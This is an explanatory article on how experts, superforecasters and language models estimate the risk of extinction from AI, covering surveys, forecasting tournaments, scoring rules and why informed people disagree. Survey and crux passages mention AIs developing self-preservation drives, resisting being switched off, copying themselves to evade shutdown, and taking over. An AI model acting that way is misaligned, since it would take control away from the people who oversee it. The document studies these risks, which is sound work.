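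When sceptics don't give numbers, any average of public estimates will be too high. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the views of five people. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, Dario Amodei of Anthropic 10–25% and Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. The median of these four estimates, using the middle of each range, is about 19%, almost double the ESPAI's. It leaves out the fifth person, LeCun, a sceptic who gives no number.

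Public statements have other problems as a guide to expert opinion. Survey organisers at least know whom they invited and how many didn't reply, but nobody has a list of all the experts reporters might have quoted. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2% and has nothing dramatic to say about it is unlikely to make the news. The figures experts give in public also refer to different outcomes, from human extinction to a loss of control over society.

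It isn't clear whether people exaggerate or understate their fears in public. Coxon claims that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times. When safety researchers discussed the 2021 survey, one admitted giving unusually low estimates to people he thought would be put off by high ones. But people who want attention for a cause have a reason to give high estimates.

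Irving's and Nanda's estimates come from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 when SMARTmania reported on them. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part and that a disproportionate share came from safety teams. The interviews are good evidence that some people who have helped build these systems fear extinction, but not of how common that fear is among their colleagues.

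### Language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the ESPAI's general question in November 2026. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered that question in 2023. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. According to the paper, the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect the training data, including published expert surveys, and developers' choices in shaping the models' behaviour. The explanations in 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The narrow range is therefore not evidence that the models' estimates are more accurate than researchers', and it may give people who ask a chatbot for the odds the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist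 among humans.

### Inside knowledge, money and self-selection

One explanation for the high figures from safety specialists is that some of them work at the leading companies and have inside knowledge. If this is the main reason for the gap, the ESPAI's median is probably too low, because its sample includes too few of these people.

But the gap between safety specialists and other AI researchers is older than the systems people now find alarming. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, safety specialists gave medians of 10% to 30%, while the ESPAI's median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. MIRI's staff gave much higher figures than OpenAI's, although OpenAI was building the most advanced systems. These were small groups answering differently worded questions, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that inside knowledge didn't create the gap, though it may well explain some of the newer warnings,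 such as Christiano's.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than others. Their survey is poorly suited to showing this, because it didn't measure how certain people were and more than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. As Karanam notes, about 3% of respondents in both academia and industry named existential risk. This is some evidence that inside knowledge doesn't have a large effect on opinion, but "industry" here includes many firms far from the frontier of AI development.

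Financial interest could raise or lower experts' estimates. The Los Angeles Times reports that some cynics think the biggest AI companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would hinder new competitors. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. But companies also have reasons to reassure customers and investors, and Coxon accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of playing down how powerful their systems could become. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, encourages people to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

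The survey evidence fits the idea that company staff play down AI's risks better than the idea that they exaggerate them. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. UCL respondents who worked for firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Neither result is about extinction, and people who distrust the companies may avoid working for them. But if company staff were exaggerating the danger to attract regulation, they should have expressed more concern than the other experts. That motive also can't explain the figures from MIRI, which has no AI product to protect from competitors.

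Self-selection is the best-supported explanation for the gap. People who think AI could kill everyone have a much stronger reason to go into safety work than people who find the idea absurd. Nanda says he would leave his job if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Self-selection would produce a gap even if both groups had the same information, and it would have done so as easily in 2021 as in 2026. Colleagues may then reinforce each other's views, which could partly explain why MIRI's staff differed so much from everyone else.

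The high median among safety specialists is weak independent evidence of danger, because a belief in that danger is a large part of what brought them into the field. This self-selection doesn't show that they are wrong, since a researcher who spent a year studying the arguments, found them convincing and changed careers had a good reason to join.

Better surveys could separate these explanations. An outside organisation could anonymously survey a random sample of staff at the leading companies, including people who work on products and infrastructure, using the ESPAI's questions. If they gave higher estimates of the risk than academics, that would support the inside-knowledge explanation, especially if they had been no more worried than academics when they joined. Asking new safety researchers for an estimate in their first week and again two years later would show how much of their concern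 came from the work.

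## Forecasting tournaments and their record of accuracy

Someone who answers the ESPAI may spend only a few minutes on extinction and never finds out whether the answer was any good. Participants in a forecasting tournament do much more work. They write down their reasons, argue in teams, and can revise their forecasts. The organisers choose some participants for their past accuracy, pay for good forecasts, and score the ones that come due.

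Choosing forecasters for their accuracy goes back to the Good Judgment Project, the winning entry by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers in a forecasting competition run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, labelled the top 2% each year "superforecasters", and put them in teams together the following year. However, superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics rather than technical subjects such as AI.

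### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock also helped to organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. There were four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams that contained only superforecasters or only specialists, discussed their reasons and revised their forecasts.
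3. The organisers mixed the teams, so that superforecasters and specialists argued with each other directly.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members made their last revisions.

Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament asked about two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all people die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI causes each outcome:

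| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

News reports that give 3% as the tournament's result are citing the forecasts of a group of 29 participants. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction was about an eighth as high.

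Specialists in other fields also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, but the two groups disagreed more about AI than about most subjects. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters'.

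The extinction question also asks about a very extreme outcome. Some teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them. This argument supports a low probability of extinction, but not of permanent disempowerment, which the tournament didn't ask about.

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

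The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later, more focused discussion among 22 people, who started even further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.

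This is reason to doubt that superforecasters give low estimates only because they have not heard the case for danger, since they had months to hear it from specialists and most were unpersuaded. It is equally reason to doubt that the specialists had overlooked some simple objection.

Not all skilled forecasters give low numbers. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, had put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. A takeover differs from both outcomes in the tournament because it could leave most people alive, but the commenter thought the gap between the forecasts was too large to be explained entirely by the definitions.

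### Rewards for questions nobody can settle

The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100. For these later years they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The people who predicted the others best got the highest scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes this method, among several others, for questions with no timely answer.

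The idea is that if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, a participant's best guess at what other careful people will say is also their best guess at the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that this has worked elsewhere, for example in predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but doubt that it suits forecasts of extinction from AI. If there is little evidence to find, more effort won't bring anyone closer to the truth, and the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from a number already published. The tournament's own medians could now become that starting point for future forecasts.

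Hadshar reports that participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%. The better judges may have been less worried, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The scores measure how well people understood the other participants, which may have little to do with understanding AI.

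### The panel's catastrophe questions in 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project, begun in 2025, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts, far more AI experts than the tournament had.

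Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table takes the experts' answers under these scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the medians for the question without a scenario from Insider.gr.

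| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Much of their uncertainty about the danger therefore comes from uncertainty about how capable AI will become. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

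The outcome is nearly the same as the tournament's, so the results can be compared. The superforecasters' median for 2100 barely changed, from 2.13% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2026. The experts' median fell from 12% to 5%, although AI had become far more capable in the meantime. The fall is more likely to come from a difference in which experts took part than from experts becoming less worried. The tournament's 30 AI experts had agreed to spend months on existential risk, which probably appeals most to people who already take it seriously, and the panel is a much broader group. If this explains the fall, part of the large gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 was also due to which experts took part.

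The panel also forecast much smaller disasters, and this time the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts. The median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that the harm will reach hundreds of millions of people.

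A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Across all the panel's questions in their paper, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP results after a reader noticed that it had misdescribed a question about what other people would say, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting that 20% of a panel will pick an answer is different from giving that answer a 20% chance of being right.

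### How scoring works

To check forecasts fairly, organisers need a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. The most common is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

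One of the tournament's questions asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Treating each figure as a single forecast gives these scores:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84.

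Both scores are very bad. The experts' forecast was nearly four times as high, but their score was only slightly better because both groups had thought the event very unlikely.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

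Only the first part depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.10 if they report 0%, and 0.13 if they report 30%.

The rule also works poorly for rare events. A person who believes an event has a 10% chance but reports 0% loses very little on average. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by only 0.0001, although the first estimate is 10,000 times the second.

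### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on all four of the AI tests it discusses. Three of these are benchmarks, standard question sets that developers use to compare models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

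| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The AI experts' forecasts were clearly closer. But progress in language models drove all four results, so they are more like one big surprise than four separate ones.

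Expecting fast progress made specialists' forecasts more accurate for AI but too optimistic for climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the domain experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was about twice as large.

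Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

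The institute tested whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different views on existential risk by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This undermines a popular argument for the superforecasters' figure, that people with a better record are less worried, but it doesn't support the experts' figure either. A test based on 38 questions on several subjects could also easily miss a modest relationship.

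The superforecasters' own answers suggest that they should have raised their estimates of danger after forecasting AI benchmark results so badly, but not to the experts' level. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and for extinction by 2200 it was 3%. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. Even on this assumption, the superforecasters' median for 2100 was about a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, and the benchmark results provide very little evidence about that.

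Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since then. In the fourth round of LEAP questions, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Such misses are a good reason to be suspicious of forecasts of slow progress. They are weaker evidence about AI's effects on jobs and science or the risk of catastrophe, because models often improve faster on tests than in practice.

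The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results should provide more evidence about who understands the pace of AI. They will be less useful for judging forecasts of extinction by 2100, because almost everyone in the tournament gave a very low probability to extinction by 2030, so survival until then won't favour either side.

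### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do. Statisticians call these events a reference class. People have suggested reference classes for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction.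 But that trend would describe present systems, and the worry is about future ones.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that size hits, and researchers can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave.

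That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting an event so unlike an election. They also point to the wide spread of answers. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the graph. These figures differ by at least a factor of 100.

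Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show that someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Even so, they calculate that the first would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first would need about a hundred million.

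Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events, which doesn't fit a tournament. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. That is far fewer than a trillion, but the tournament had 38 answers after almost three years, so the conclusion holds in practice.

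Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while overstating a rare risk brings almost no penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. This incentive can't have directly affected the tournament's figures for 2050 and 2100, because those used reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor choose not to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the danger because, they say, people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates and should therefore have to defend them.

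Narayanan and Kapoor write in the essay that anyone who does want to use the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that specialists predict less well. But a year later the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that the superforecasters had been less accurate on AI.

In September 2026 they republished the essay, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They say the estimates are no more rigorous than in 2024, although politicians now hear them much more often. They object that people who hear "10%" assume a tested method produced it, as with almost every other forecast they hear. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they support forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

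### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments relying on numbers that forecasters can't justify to the people whom the resulting policies would burden. Some critics miss this main point and say that the two misunderstand probability. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of failing to grasp the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and can apply to an event that has never happened.

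A better reply is Katja Grace's point that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cost 10 million lives through delayed medical advances, but would halve the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those lives, the pause is worthwhile if

p × 0.5 × 8 billion > 10 million,

which means that *p*, the chance of extinction without a pause, is above 0.25%. A government that believed these (invented) costs and benefits and still rejected the pause would be acting as if the risk were lower than that.

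With these inputs, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above the threshold, so the decision is the same whichever is right. But if the pause would reduce the risk by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 1.25%, and the two groups' figures lead to opposite decisions. A doctoral student who models AI risk argues more generally, in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, that P(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions, and that the work should start by finding the thresholds at which a decision would change.

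Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such calculations are dangerous when the stakes are this large. Multiplying billions of lives by almost any probability gives a huge number, which could seem to justify very harsh measures based on a guess. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward would be infinite.

The strength of that worry depends on what the measure costs, because rough guesses can support cheap precautions much more safely than expensive ones. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same kind of arithmetic to explain why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage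 points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Nobody can check the 0.1 figure, but if the true effect were a thousand times smaller, the expected number would still be about 8,000, enough to justify the institute. An error that large would undermine the case for halting AI development, because halting it would cost so much more.

Refusing to use a numerical estimate of the risk isn't neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development and say that such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

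The reader is right, which leaves Narayanan and Kapoor with the principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many people will accept that, but others may think a company also needs to justify itself before it exposes everyone to a danger that reasonable people believe in. The lack of reliable probabilities doesn't settle which side should have the burden of proof.

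Governments also have options between trusting a single percentage and ignoring experts. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best available evidence but argues that policymakers can ask for more than probabilities. A simple option is to ask experts whether they think the risk is above or below a threshold. In the example of the pause, someone who can't choose between 2% and 20% can still say that the risk is above 1.25%.

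## Why informed experts disagree

After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Self-selection explains why worried people end up in safety work, but not why the arguments worried them and left others unmoved. One side may know something the other doesn't, or expect faster progress over the next few years. The two sides may also have different ideas of what AI is, or want different kinds of evidence before they believe a prediction of unprecedented disaster.

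### Objections from AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The interviews covered the main arguments that AI could be dangerous, including the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want (the alignment problem) and the tendency of systems with almost any goal to seek resources and their own survival (instrumental convergence).

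Severin Field later used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the transcripts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reworded the top nine as statements, some supporting the case for danger and some opposing it, and asked AI experts to rate them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

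| Statement | Share agreeing | Average, academics | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
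| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them rated the statements.

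Field found two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe future systems won't have goals of their own, an off switch will always work, and the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Individual experts often mix these clusters of beliefs. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives, but the two groups disagreed much more about whether people could switch such a system off. The survey included so few safety researchers that this is only suggestive, but the two groups seem more divided over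 whether people could stop a system with its own goals than over whether such systems will exist.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with safety research more often than they disagree with it. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, was similarly unfamiliar to 58%. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

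But the association is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation also doesn't show that learning the concepts changes minds. People who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers, who know the terms through their work, may account for part of the correlation.

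People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives, although most couldn't have said much about "instrumental convergence". About 40% were just as unfamiliar with each of two standard machine-learning terms.

Field also tested whether arguments change opinions by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. None had a statistically significant effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

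A longer conversation may do more. When Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This gives more support to the idea that argument matters, but the effect is self-reported and need not mean that people became more worried.

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event.

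As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The effect depended on what they had heard before:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
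|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is decent evidence that hearing the case for danger can raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. The study had no comparison group or follow-up survey, and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares also co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the results are little guide to how sceptics would have reacted.

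Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who didn't, much as in the 2023 ESPAI. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who had heard the arguments and found them silly probably didn't attend. But well-informed people still disagree substantially, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of disagreement.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

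The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much harder test in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group.

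The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Both groups then debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with a member of the other group. They summarised each other's views and tried to find questions that could settle the dispute. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

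Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted only human extinction, or a collapse of humanity's population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's that lasted at least a million years. A world in which billions of people lived under permanent AI control wouldn't count.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
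| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Some of the small change in estimates came from events outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying more attention to the danger.

At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. For the sceptics, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong. For the concerned group, both listed fast progress and the lack of any known way to align advanced AI. Ignorance of each other's arguments is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without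 seeing why others find it convincing.

The organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so large changes of mind were unlikely. Such changes are also far from routine in other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

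The strict definition wasn't the main cause of the gap either. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%.

### Questions that could change their minds

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the danger. Nearly all of the 37 versions they tested would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated what chance of catastrophe each person should expect if the answer was "no".

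To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much someone can expect the answer to change their estimate. In an example adapted from theirs, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The question is whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown. Suppose she thinks they would find this in 49% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 31.5% of the others. The overall chance of the finding is then

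0.49 × 0.20 + 0.315 × 0.80 = 0.35.

Bayes' rule gives her new estimate if the testers do find it:

P(catastrophe | finding) = (0.49 × 0.20) / 0.35 = 28%.

If they don't, it is (0.51 × 0.20) / 0.65 = 15.7%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new estimates average 20%, as they must, because someone who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. What Alice can expect is to move some distance in one direction or the other. The size of a move from *p* to *q* is

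D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

With logarithms to base 10, the move to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and the move to 15.7% a size of 0.0027. The value of the question is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

On this scale, learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so the question is about 2% as informative as knowing the outcome. That is close to the median value of the concerned group's best questions. The logarithm makes changes between small probabilities count for more. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles someone's estimate and often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

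The table gives each group's median estimates of catastrophe by 2100 for some of the most informative questions.

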